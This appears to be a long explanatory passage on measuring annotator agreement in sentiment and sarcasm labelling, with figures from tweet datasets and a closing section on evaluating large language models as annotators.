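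Ten tweets are also too few for a stable estimate. If the workers had agreed that one of the two disputed tweets was positive, nominal alpha would have risen from 0.55 to 0.75. Researchers usually gauge this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means they resample the texts many times, recalculate alpha each time and report the range.

An overall agreement score can hide which labels annotators disagree on. For *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022), three native speakers per language labelled about 30,000 tweets in each of Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. In Hausa, Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for "positive" but only 0.30 for "mixed". When the team reduced five classes to three, overall kappa for Hausa rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Some of that rise resulted directly from the team's procedure. The team dropped tweets without two positive, negative or neutral labels, and where two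 annotators agreed on one of those and the third had chosen "mixed" or "indeterminate", it changed the third label to match.

High agreement does not make labels correct. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a project on classifying television violence that focused on getting annotators to agree and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. Strict rules can make labels consistent without making them match how viewers of a show, or readers of a tweet, would judge it.

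### Agreement in 1.6 million tweets

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) applied these measures to more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. The 83 annotators were native speakers, except for English, and were not an open crowd. They marked each tweet as negative, neutral or positive according to the writer's attitude. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by two people or by the same person. Repeat labels from the same person measure self-agreement, or how consistently that person labels the same text.

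The researchers then trained support vector machines on the labels and scored them with alpha too, treating each classifier as another annotator. Support vector machines draw boundaries between classes using features such as the words and word pairs in a tweet. They are an older type of model, so their scores don't indicate what a current model could achieve with the same labels. The figures below are interval alphas for the full datasets.

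| Language | Self-agreement | Agreement between annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.739 | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Slovenian | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.443 |
| Bulgarian | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| German | 0.666 | 0.344 | 0.425 |
| Spanish | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.110 |

The English classifier was still improving when the labelled tweets ran out, at about 90,000. The Polish one peaked at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets and then fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that labelling over 200,000 had been unnecessary. That was true for their classifier, but a model able to learn more from each tweet might have kept improving.

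The Spanish labels failed because the annotator who labelled more than 95% of the tweets was inconsistent. Self-agreement was only 0.244 on the 40,116 tweets this person labelled twice. Such labels give a classifier very little to learn from, and the researchers called the work on more than 250,000 Spanish tweets largely a waste. Having the annotator label a few hundred tweets twice at the start would have exposed the problem.

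The German labels had a different problem. The two annotators who labelled over 90% of the tweets were each fairly consistent, with self-agreement of 0.590 and 0.760, but overall agreement between annotators was only 0.344. The classifier trained on everyone's labels soon got worse as the team added data. When the team trained a separate classifier on each person's labels, the one for the more consistent annotator was still improving at the end.

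Pooling data can also hide a bad batch. The team originally combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets, and self-agreement across the combined set was 0.763. Nearly all the repeated tweets were Croatian or Bosnian, each labelled by one consistent person, but self-agreement on the few repeated Serbian tweets was 0.205.

Excluding the poorest datasets, interval alpha was on average 18% higher than nominal alpha, so annotators confused neighbouring classes more often than opposite ones. Raw agreement would have misranked some datasets. Annotators of a separate set of tweets about Dow Jones shares had higher raw agreement than the Polish annotators (0.749 against 0.614) but lower alpha (0.438 against 0.571), largely because more than two-thirds of the share tweets were neutral.

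Mozetič and colleagues suggest, based on these results, aiming for an alpha above 0.6 for self-agreement and above 0.4 for agreement between annotators. These are rules of thumb from 17 datasets, and the right thresholds for another task could be quite different.

### Does agreement cap a classifier's score?

The study's main hypothesis is that agreement between annotators is roughly the highest score a classifier can reach. *Rule Writing or Annotation* had already treated annotators' scores against the gold standard on a grammatical task as an upper bound for systems trained on their labels.

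The Polish and Slovenian results fit the hypothesis, since both classifiers levelled off just below the agreement between annotators. The Bulgarian classifier peaked slightly above annotator agreement, at 0.378 against 0.367, but the margins of error overlap. The German classifier is a clearer exception, at 0.425 ± 0.018 against 0.344 ± 0.026. Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement below 0.4 is too low to indicate how difficult a task is, which protects the hypothesis by excluding the cases that contradict it.

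A classifier can agree with an annotator more often than another annotator does, because it averages out the annotators' individual errors. Suppose a large set of tweets is half truly positive and half truly negative, and each annotator labels 80% correctly, with independent errors. Two annotators agree on 68% of tweets, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The errors are random, so the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of tweet, and a suitable classifier with enough data can learn it. That classifier agrees with any one annotator 80% of the time. After correcting for chance, the annotators' agreement is 0.36 with each other and 0.60 with the classifier. In this simple case, a classifier's chance-corrected agreement with an annotator can be as high as the square root of the agreement between annotators.

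*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same effect in simulations. Two artificial annotators, whose answers were partly random, each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and both labelled 100 test examples. Their kappa with each other averaged only 0.16, but a logistic regression trained on their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation could equally represent one person labelling the test set twice, which means self-agreement is not a ceiling on model performance either.

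When the researchers made one annotator more willing than the other to answer "positive", the classifier's advantage grew. It learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The same may have happened in German. Alternatively, one of the two main annotators may have labelled most of the German tweets, in which case the classifier could score well by imitating that person.

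The simulated classifier fell behind mainly when the annotators used information that it lacked. When it lacked only a little, it still came out ahead, even when the annotators' kappa was a respectable 0.61. The classifiers of 2016 lacked a great deal, since counts of words and word pairs miss most irony and context. This probably explains why the English and Polish scores stayed below the agreement between annotators.

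Annotator agreement still helps predict a classifier's score, because noisy labels lower both. The two had a correlation of 0.48 across the basic simulations. But a classifier whose score has reached the level of agreement between its annotators may still have more to learn from the data.

Whether disagreement among workers limits a classifier's accuracy depends on which label counts as correct. Suppose 70% of all workers would call "Well, they're headphones" negative and the rest would call it neutral. A classifier will be wrong at least 30% of the time if it is tested against the label of one randomly chosen worker, but it can be right every time if it is tested against the majority label of a large crowd. In general, the lowest possible error against a random worker is 1 minus the share of workers who would choose the most popular label.

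In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tried to estimate this minimum for GoEmotions, with the emotions grouped into seven classes. A public classifier had an error rate of 38.8% against individual raters. The estimated share of that error that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. Estimation is difficult mainly because most comments have only about three raters. If 80% of all possible raters would choose "joy", three of them will still all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a simple count will then show no ambiguity. Correcting for this requires assumptions about how ambiguity varies between comments.

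Inoshita's most cautious conclusion is that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. Even this conclusion assumes that raters' mistakes are scattered at random or follow the overall frequency of the labels. If a third of the raters misread a slang word in the same way, the method would count much of the resulting disagreement as ambiguity.

### Diagnosing a disputed text

Some disagreements cannot be resolved from the text. Muhammad and colleagues cite a Yorùbá sentence that, without its accents, can mean either that the children washed the dishes or that they broke them. Many Twitter users leave the accents out, and then even a careful annotator cannot tell which meaning was intended. Other disagreements occur because an annotator makes a slip or does not know a word.

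The cheapest check is to give the same worker the same text again after a delay, mixed in with new texts. A worker who changes their answer either made a mistake or finds the text hard to label. If two workers each repeat their own answer but still disagree, they probably read the text or the instructions differently. The Bulgarian figures seem to fit this pattern on a large scale. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.72, but their agreement with each other was only 0.37, so clearer shared guidelines would probably have helped more than removing careless workers. Repeat labelling cannot catch errors that a worker makes consistently, such as reading "sick" as a complaint every time. Some workers may also remember their first answer, which would inflate self-agreement.

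Asking workers to write down their reasons can expose stable errors. A worker who writes "The bass makes them feel ill" has misread the review, while "sounds resigned" is a defensible reason for marking "Well, they're headphones" as negative. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this check in VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. A label is probably a mistake if annotators reject their own explanation for it, and an item is probably ambiguous if they accept explanations for several different labels. The method is slow, and its results depend on the judges. Someone who doesn't know the slang may accept a wrong explanation, and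 a fluent writer can make a poor reading sound reasonable.

More labels give a better estimate of how people divide over a text. If 60% of all workers would call a tweet positive, the share among five workers has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points. With 50 workers, it is 7 points. Five labels per tweet, as in the McGill study, leave a lot of doubt about any single tweet. A tweet that 90% of workers would call positive still gets a three-to-two positive majority 7% of the time. Fifty labels would remove most of that doubt, but they would not show why workers disagreed. The minority might have noticed irony, or might not have known a word.

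Statistical models use all the labels at once to divide disagreement among its possible sources. Chew and colleagues adapt one from survey research and psychology. In their model, the tendency of annotator *i* to label text *j* correctly on occasion *t* is a sum:

*Y*\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The term μⱼ stands for the text's true label, βⱼ for its difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ for passing conditions such as tiredness. A function such as the logistic turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a typical annotator scores 2 on an easy text, which means an 88% chance of the correct label. A hard text that lowers the score by 1.5 reduces the chance to 62%. A weak annotator who scores 1 point below the typical annotator on the same hard text has a 38% chance.

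For subjective tasks, a second version of the model gives each worker a personal truth, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that worker's lasting interpretation of that text. Which of these terms researchers can estimate depends on the data. When many workers label overlapping sets of texts, researchers can separate difficult texts from unusual workers. Separating a lasting interpretation from a passing slip requires the same worker to label the same text more than once, because either can produce a single unexpected answer. Researchers also need an outside standard of correctness, since they cannot tell from the labels alone which answers are right.

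When Chew and colleagues applied the model to VariErr, the results depended heavily on what counted as an error. They first measured errors against a consensus label, the one whose explanations had won the most approval. Errors then varied more between texts (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own explanation, errors varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between texts (0.05).

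Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their evidence is thin. With only four annotators, one unusual person can dominate the estimate. Someone who judges their own explanations harshly will also look error-prone in the second analysis. When the researchers modelled who accepted whose explanations, they found large differences in strictness between judges (1.08) but nearly as much variation between texts (0.97). Certain pairs also tended to accept each other's explanations, though the researchers acknowledge that these pairs may share a rule of thumb or training rather than a point of view.

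The experiment also does not measure temporary conditions well, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label. The second takes account of the annotator's later verdict on the explanation, but nobody labelled the items again from scratch. A study of sentiment labels would need the same workers to label many of the same texts, and to label some of those texts twice.

Separating the causes of disagreement is useful because they have different remedies. Clearer instructions may help when texts are difficult, practice rounds when workers apply the wrong standard, and shorter sessions when workers are tired. It is easy to pick the wrong remedy without data that distinguish these causes. In *NaijaSenti*, agreement fell over 30 batches of 1,000 tweets even as the annotators gained experience. They may have grown tired or begun to apply different standards, or the later tweets may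 have been harder.

All of these methods can miss an error that every worker makes, such as misreading "sick". Researchers therefore need someone who knows the community's language to check a sample of the texts the workers agreed on, as well as the disputed ones.

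## Labelling sarcastic text

A sarcastic writer expresses one feeling in words that suggest another. Readers who miss the sarcasm tend to make the same mistake, because they take the words literally. Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, give the example "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday". The word "thanks" is positive, but the gold label for the whole tweet is negative.

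### From author to classifier

The tweet comes from a set of tweets that all originally had the hashtag #sarcasm, so its author presumably did not want to work on Sunday. The Mechanical Turk workers who labelled the set saw the tweets without the hashtag. To recognise the complaint, they had to know that many people dislike Sunday shifts and guess that this author was one of them. Someone short of money could have posted the same words sincerely.

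A simple bag-of-words classifier does worse than crowd workers on sarcastic tweets. If it gives "thanks" a weight of 1.5 and every other word a weight of 0, it assigns a sarcastic tweet containing "thanks" once an 82% chance of being positive. A neural network can learn that "thanks" before an unwelcome event usually introduces a complaint, but only if most such tweets in its training data are labelled correctly.

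Missed sarcasm causes feature-dependent noise. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 complaints, 100 are sarcastic and begin with "thanks". Workers take 30 of those as sincere and mislabel 18 of the other 900 by accident. Fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, but almost two-thirds of the errors fall on complaints that begin with "thanks", and those errors all make the word look more positive than it is.

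### Comparing authors' and readers' labels

Researchers distinguish intended sarcasm, which the author reports having meant, from perceived sarcasm, which a reader reports seeing. To compare the two, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. They also had users explain what made the first tweet sarcastic and rewrite it without the sarcasm. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old so that people couldn't write one for the survey. A linguist then checked the sarcastic tweets and removed those with an unclear or unjustified explanation. The final dataset, *iSarcasm*, has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

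For the test set, the researchers collected three more labels per tweet from other people on Prolific and took the majority answer.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw no sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not mean sarcasm | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their writers meant as sarcastic (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets that readers called sarcastic (45%) were not meant that way. The readers also disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

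Of the tweets readers called sarcastic, 45% were false alarms, but this share depends on how common sarcasm is. Authors meant 19% of these tweets sarcastically. If they had meant only 10% that way and readers made errors at the same rates, the share of false alarms would be about 63%.

Some of the sarcasm was probably impossible to recognise from the text alone. One Twitter user thanked somebody for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. According to the explanation, the writer signing the books had embarrassed the user in front of a large audience.

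Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers should not trust sarcasm labels from anyone but the text's writer. But their own labels do not depend only on the writers. More than a third of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets that users submitted did not reach the final dataset. All but one of the non-sarcastic tweets did, so the linguist's judgement probably accounts for most of the losses. Users also chose which tweets to submit, and may have picked clearer or more memorable examples than their usual sarcasm.

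The researchers also tested seven neural-network sarcasm detectors on the iSarcasm test set. The best had an F1 of 0.364 for the sarcastic class, against 0.616 for the readers' majority label. The same network had scored 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag, but sarcasm was much more common in that dataset, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Labelling every tweet in the iSarcasm test set as sarcastic would give an F1 of about 0.32. All seven detectors scored close to that, so they had learned very little about what the tweets' writers meant.

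### Whose view to record

Whether author intent is the right standard for labelling sarcasm depends on how the labels will be used. An employer who wants to know how staff feel about Sunday shifts needs to know that a "thanks" for one was a complaint, even if every other reader missed it. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy recommend using intended sarcasm for opinion mining and perceived sarcasm for detecting hate speech.

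If labels are meant to reflect readers' views, the choice of readers matters. For *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020), Oprea and Magdy collected 240 tweets, half from British women and half from American men, all aged 25 to 34. Several groups of readers then labelled them. The table shows the results for the women's tweets.

| Readers of the British women's tweets | Share of intended sarcasm found | Share of "sarcastic" labels that were right |
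|---|---|---|
| British women aged 25 to 34 | 63% | 65% |
| British women over 45 | 63% | 48% |
| Women aged 25 to 34, fluent but not native in English | 62% | 49% |
| American men over 45 | 62% | 46% |

The groups found about the same amount of sarcasm, but the older and non-native readers more often saw it where the author had not meant it. For the American men's tweets, the reader's age alone made no significant difference, though non-native speakers again saw unintended sarcasm more often. Each half of the collection had only 30 sarcastic tweets, so a larger study could produce quite different figures.

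### Hashtags and authors' ratings

Researchers can easily collect sarcastic text by searching for hashtags such as #sarcasm, but some of the resulting labels are wrong. A tweet such as "#sarcasm annoys me!" is about sarcasm without being sarcastic. Researchers also usually treat every tweet without the tag as sincere, which mislabels any sarcastic tweet that lacks it. None of the tweets in the iSarcasm dataset contains one of the usual tags, so a hashtag search would have missed all 777 sarcastic ones.

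Ellen Riloff and colleagues published a Twitter dataset in 2013 that can be used to compare sarcasm hashtags with readers' judgments. Half of its 3,200 tweets originally contained #sarcasm or #sarcastic. Riloff's team removed these tags and had three annotators label each tweet. In *Exploring Author Context*, Oprea and Magdy checked 701 of the original tweets for sarcasm tags. They found one in 217 (43%) of the 509 tweets that the annotators had labelled non-sarcastic, and in all but 2 of the 192 labelled sarcastic. *iSarcasm* reports a recount of 1,832 of the tweets, which found that annotators had labelled 58% of the tagged ones non-sarcastic.

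These figures do not show whether the annotators missed real sarcasm or some users applied the tag loosely. People have most reason to add #sarcasm when they fear that the words alone will mislead, so hashtag datasets may contain too much sarcasm that readers can't recognise once the tag is removed. If so, readers' error rates on these datasets would not apply to sarcasm in general.

Oprea and Magdy also trained classifiers to label a tweet using only its author's earlier tweets. On the Riloff tweets, the best of these classifiers had an F1 of 0.55 when predicting the annotators' labels and 0.83 when predicting the hashtags. The researchers take this as a sign that a person's history reveals a tendency to be sarcastic but not how others will read a tweet. That history might equally reveal a habit of using the hashtag. Tagged tweets were also twice as common as tweets the annotators labelled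 sarcastic, which makes a higher F1 easier to achieve, and the test set had only 62 tweets.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024) collected sarcasm ratings of the same texts from speakers and observers in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* For their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, 188 English speakers read descriptions of everyday situations and typed what they would say to an imaginary friend or colleague called Steve. In one situation, Steve gives the speaker a watering can, although the speaker owns no plants. A typical reply was "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The speakers rated their own sarcasm from 1 to 6 only after writing all their replies, so the rating question could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Four to six observers then read each speaker's replies alongside the situations and rated them on the same scale.

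Speakers rated 31% of the 7,040 replies 4 or higher, and observers rated 34% that high, though not necessarily the same replies. Observers agreed moderately with each other, with a Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings) of 0.46 in the first round of collection and 0.56 in the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on learning from disagreement, reuses the corpus.

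Jang and Frassinelli trained three language models on the corpus, and all three predicted observers' labels better than speakers', with F1 scores of about 0.70 against 0.66 when given only the reply. The researchers suggest that a model resembles an observer, who also has to infer the speaker's motives. Averaging several observers' labels could also explain some of the gap, as with Borgholt and colleagues' film ratings. Adding the situation to the models' input raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.03.

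The corpus avoids the problems of hashtags and old tweets, but its speakers were talking to an imaginary person. Their sarcasm is mostly friendly mockery, while debate forums contain more anger and the tweets that authors submitted themselves contain more self-mockery. Models trained on one kind usually did badly on the others. For example, a model that scored 0.80 on sarcasm from debate forums scored between 0.39 and 0.54 elsewhere. Researchers should therefore collect sarcasm from the kind of source their classifier will handle.

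### Does sarcasm reverse the sentiment?

Detecting sarcasm and then flipping the label gives the right sentiment for only some sarcastic text. Rosenthal and colleagues describe sarcasm as a sign that the polarity of the message should change, which is true of "Thanks manager". But an understatement such as "This was not the best movie ever" is already negative and means something worse, so its label should not be flipped.

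In *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of whether emoji show a writer's real feeling when the words are sarcastic. For 15,398 tweets containing emoji, they used a word-list program to score the words as positive or negative and an existing emoji lexicon to score the main emoji. The two scores had the same polarity in 60.8% of non-sarcastic tweets and 55.3% of sarcastic ones. If emoji showed the real feeling and sarcasm simply reversed the words, the scores should have matched in about 39% of sarcastic tweets.

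However, emoji can be sarcastic too. A heart after "Thanks manager" would match the words and be just as insincere. The study is therefore better evidence against using a mismatch between words and emoji to detect sarcasm than against the reversal rule. Word-list programs also make many mistakes, which would obscure any difference between the two groups.

The SemEval-2014 set has 86 sarcastic tweets with a sentiment label for the whole message: 40 negative, 33 positive and 13 neutral. The workers could not see the hashtag marking the tweets as sarcastic, so they may have taken some complaints literally and labelled them positive.

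That explanation is less likely for the political tweets in *Dynamic Allocation of Crowd Contributions for Sentiment Analysis* (Sameki, Gentil and colleagues, 2016), because experts in political communication labelled both the sarcasm and the sentiment. In the sarcastic tweets, which were about four candidates in the 2016 US presidential primaries, the experts found 48 negative attitudes towards a candidate, 30 neutral and 5 positive. Sarcasm about politicians is evidently seldom praise, but flipping a positive label to negative would give the wrong label for the neutral attitudes, which made up more than a third of the total.

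### How classifiers score on sarcastic tweets

SemEval-2014 measured how much sarcasm hurt the sentiment classifiers of the time. Teams submitted a total of 50 sets of predictions for whole messages, without knowing which tweets came from the sarcastic set. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes, multiplied by 100.

| System | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets |
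|---|---|---|
| TeamX | 70.96 | 56.50 |
| coooolll | 70.14 | 46.66 |
| NRC-Canada | 69.85 | 58.16 |
| Always "positive" | 34.6 | 27.7 |

TeamX had the best score on ordinary tweets, and NRC-Canada had the best on sarcastic ones. All but one of the 50 submissions did worse on the sarcastic tweets. The different mix of classes explains some of the drop, since positive tweets made up 53% of the ordinary set and 38% of the sarcastic one, and the always-positive program also scored lower on the sarcastic set. With only 86 sarcastic tweets, small differences between systems mean little. The scores on sarcastic tweets may also be too high, because a classifier that took a complaint literally was marked correct if the workers had taken it literally too.

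In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) used a sentiment classifier trained on tweets to classify 3,468 tweets from a follow-up to the iSarcasm dataset. The follow-up has no sentiment labels, so he could compare only the classifier's confidence, which averaged 0.741 on sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the others. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Going by his figures, if one picks a sarcastic and a non-sarcastic tweet at random, the classifier will be less confident about the sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. Low confidence is therefore a poor way to find sarcastic tweets for people to check.

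Low classifier confidence can still identify other difficult texts. On 5,000 Yelp reviews, the same classifier was 82.2% accurate overall but only 41.3% accurate on the 14% of reviews where its confidence was below 0.6.

Most of the published evidence on large language models is about detecting sarcasm, not the sentiment behind it. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that these models struggled with sarcasm and irony in sentiment analysis. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) found that asking Google's gemini-1.5-flash to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%. They also cite a 2024 benchmark in which smaller models trained for the task beat GPT-4 and ten other large models. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so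 the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### A procedure for sarcastic text

Researchers can limit the damage by asking about sentiment and sarcasm separately. For the manager tweet, they would ask workers how the writer feels about the Sunday shift, then whether the writer is being sarcastic. Rosenthal and colleagues offered "definitely", "probably" and "not" as answers to the second question. Mohammad's shorter questionnaire instead lists "sarcastic or mocking" as an alternative to "positive" and "negative", so a worker who chooses it does not record what the writer feels. With separate answers, researchers can tell a worker who missed the sarcasm ("positive, not sarcastic") from one who saw it ("negative, sarcastic") and don't need a reversal rule.

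The next step is to show workers the context, preferably after they have labelled the text alone. The first label suits a text-only classifier, and the revised label should be closer to what the author meant. If the two often differ, the classifier probably needs the context as well.

Context does not make every reader more accurate. In their study of readers' backgrounds, Oprea and Magdy repeated the labelling with links to the original tweets and asked readers to look at the author's profile and other posts. Young British women then found 72% of the intended sarcasm in the tweets of other young British women, up from 63%, but the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were right fell from 65% to 58%, so their F1 stayed at 0.64. For American men over 45 reading the same tweets, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Context seems to help outsiders most, perhaps because insiders can already guess much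 of it.

Suspected sarcasm should go to more workers. Sameki and colleagues found that workers agreed on 71.2% of sarcastic political tweets and 78.3% of the others. They tested several ways to spend a budget on labelling 1,000 tweets, and measured each by the kappa between the workers' majority label and the experts' labels. In one scheme, a program predicted each tweet's difficulty from features such as its length, the number of candidates it mentioned and possible signs of sarcasm, including "lol" and words in capitals. The scheme then assigned each tweet two to seven workers. Two other schemes started with fewer workers and added more for many of the tweets on which the first workers disagreed.

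| Scheme | Labels | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers for every tweet | 3,000 | 0.612 |
| Two to seven workers, by predicted difficulty | 3,907 | 0.624 |
| Two to five workers, with extra workers after some disagreements | 3,206 | 0.630 |
| Two or three workers, with extra workers after any disagreement | 3,608 | 0.643 |
| Five workers for every tweet | 5,000 | 0.653 |

Actual disagreement was a better guide than predicted difficulty, since both schemes that used it got a higher kappa from fewer labels. But the differences between the schemes were small, and the researchers simulated most of them by drawing from labels they had already collected.

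The simplest rule is to start with three workers and add two if the first three do not all agree. This always gives the same majority as hiring five at once, because two more votes cannot outnumber three matching ones. On these tweets, it required 4,058 labels instead of 5,000. For sarcasm, it also makes sense to add the two workers when any of the first three answers "probably" or "definitely" to the sarcasm question, even if all three agree on the sentiment.

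More workers help only if most of them understand the tweet. Suppose each worker has the same chance *p* of choosing the right one of two labels, and the workers decide independently. The majority of five is then right with probability

*p*³[10(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²]

If *p* is 0.7, the majority label is right 78% of the time with three workers and 84% with five. If *p* is 0.4, because most readers take the thanks as sincere, the majority label is right 35% of the time with three workers and 32% with five. Such tweets need readers who know the author or the community. If there are none, it is safer to record the sentiment as uncertain than to use the majority label.

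## Using language models as annotators

Researchers can now send texts and labelling instructions to a large language model instead of to crowd workers. The model is cheaper and faster, and it can probably interpret more slang than many workers. Whether it is a good substitute depends on how the labels will be used. Suppose again that 70% of workers would call "Well, they're headphones" negative and 30% would call it neutral. A model that answers "negative" every time matches the majority label, which is enough for a dataset with one gold label per text. But its answers don't reflect the disagreement among workers, so they are a poor source of soft labels, which record the share of annotators who choose each class.

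### Matching the majority

A model that matches 80% of majority labels may be good or bad, depending on how often individual workers match the majority. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model can replace one worker without lowering agreement much. The program draws three human labels for each text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per text with the model's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on many resampled sets of texts. The model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

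The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. When told to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Counting each model's best prompt raised that to 95, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

Results depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models, including small ones, passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, where replacing one human label with a model's raised alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. On EPIC, a collection labelled for irony, the human labels had an alpha of 0.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on more datasets than any other model, raised it to 0.22, while two small Llama models reduced it almost to zero.

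The test measures agreement with the workers, not accuracy. If most workers misread the slang "sick" as a complaint, a model that makes the same mistake can pass, and one that interprets the slang correctly may fail. Omar and colleagues could check accuracy on one dataset, of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is reassuring, but it may not hold for sentiment, because people rarely share a misunderstanding about what a photograph shows.

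A model can also pass while failing to represent some of the annotators. Four models passed on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, but only one passed separately in each of 13 demographic groups. Always giving the most popular answer raises agreement, so passing is weak evidence that a model can reproduce the spread of human answers.

### Reproducing the spread of answers

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 GoEmotions comments and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset of emotion ratings. They asked each of four models about every text 40 times, varying how random the answers were, for a total of 640,000 responses. For GoEmotions, they compared how often a model named each emotion with how often the human raters had.

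Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is the distribution of human answers, *q* the model's distribution and *m* the average of the two, then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

where the sums run over the classes *k*. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. For the headphone review, a model that always answers "negative" has a divergence of 0.17, and one that always answers "neutral" has 0.49.

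The researchers also calculated the entropy of each distribution, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. A high correlation between human and model entropy means the model's answers vary most on the comments that divided the raters.

| Model | Average divergence from raters | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
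| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

RoBERTa is a much older and smaller model, but this version was trained on GoEmotions labels, while the other four models received only instructions. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on such labels rather than using a larger model. Their experiment can't establish that a larger model wouldn't close the gap, because all four instructed models were small or mid-sized.

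Some of the divergence also has little to do with spread. On comments where every rater chose the same emotion, the four models had average divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The instructions may explain part of this. GoEmotions raters had to be reasonably confident of an emotion to choose it, whereas the prompt told the models to select every emotion that applied. A model that added "excitement" whenever the raters unanimously chose "joy" would have a divergence of 0.31 on those comments.

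RoBERTa could learn the raters' habits from its training data, including their tendency to misread American slang, so imitating them is not always desirable. RoBERTa may also have trained on some of the test comments, since the researchers apparently sampled those comments from the whole dataset.

Even a model that predicted the true label proportions would not reach zero divergence, because the answers of a few raters only approximate those proportions. If 70% of all raters would choose one label and 30% another, the answers of three raters would diverge from those proportions by about 0.09 on average. The sample also has a much larger share of comments on which raters had no label in common (25%, against 6.3% of the full GoEmotions dataset), and the models did worst on those comments.

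The models did better on questions closer to ordinary sentiment. On EmoBank, their ratings of how pleasant a sentence was correlated with the average human rating at 0.49 to 0.67, while their ratings of how excited or dominant it was correlated at only 0.19 to 0.34. Among the GoEmotions categories, the models tracked human labels best for gratitude (0.63 to 0.76) and very poorly for approval (0.10 to 0.15). The researchers attribute this to explicit words such as "thank", the same kind of word that makes "Thanks manager" misleading.

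*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Two of the tasks were to predict how raters would divide over whether a GoEmotions comment expressed a positive emotion and whether it expressed a negative one. In 95% of matched comparisons, models captured human disagreement better when asked to estimate the share of annotators who would say yes than when asked for a label many times. The study of four models used repeated labels, so it probably understates what those models could do.

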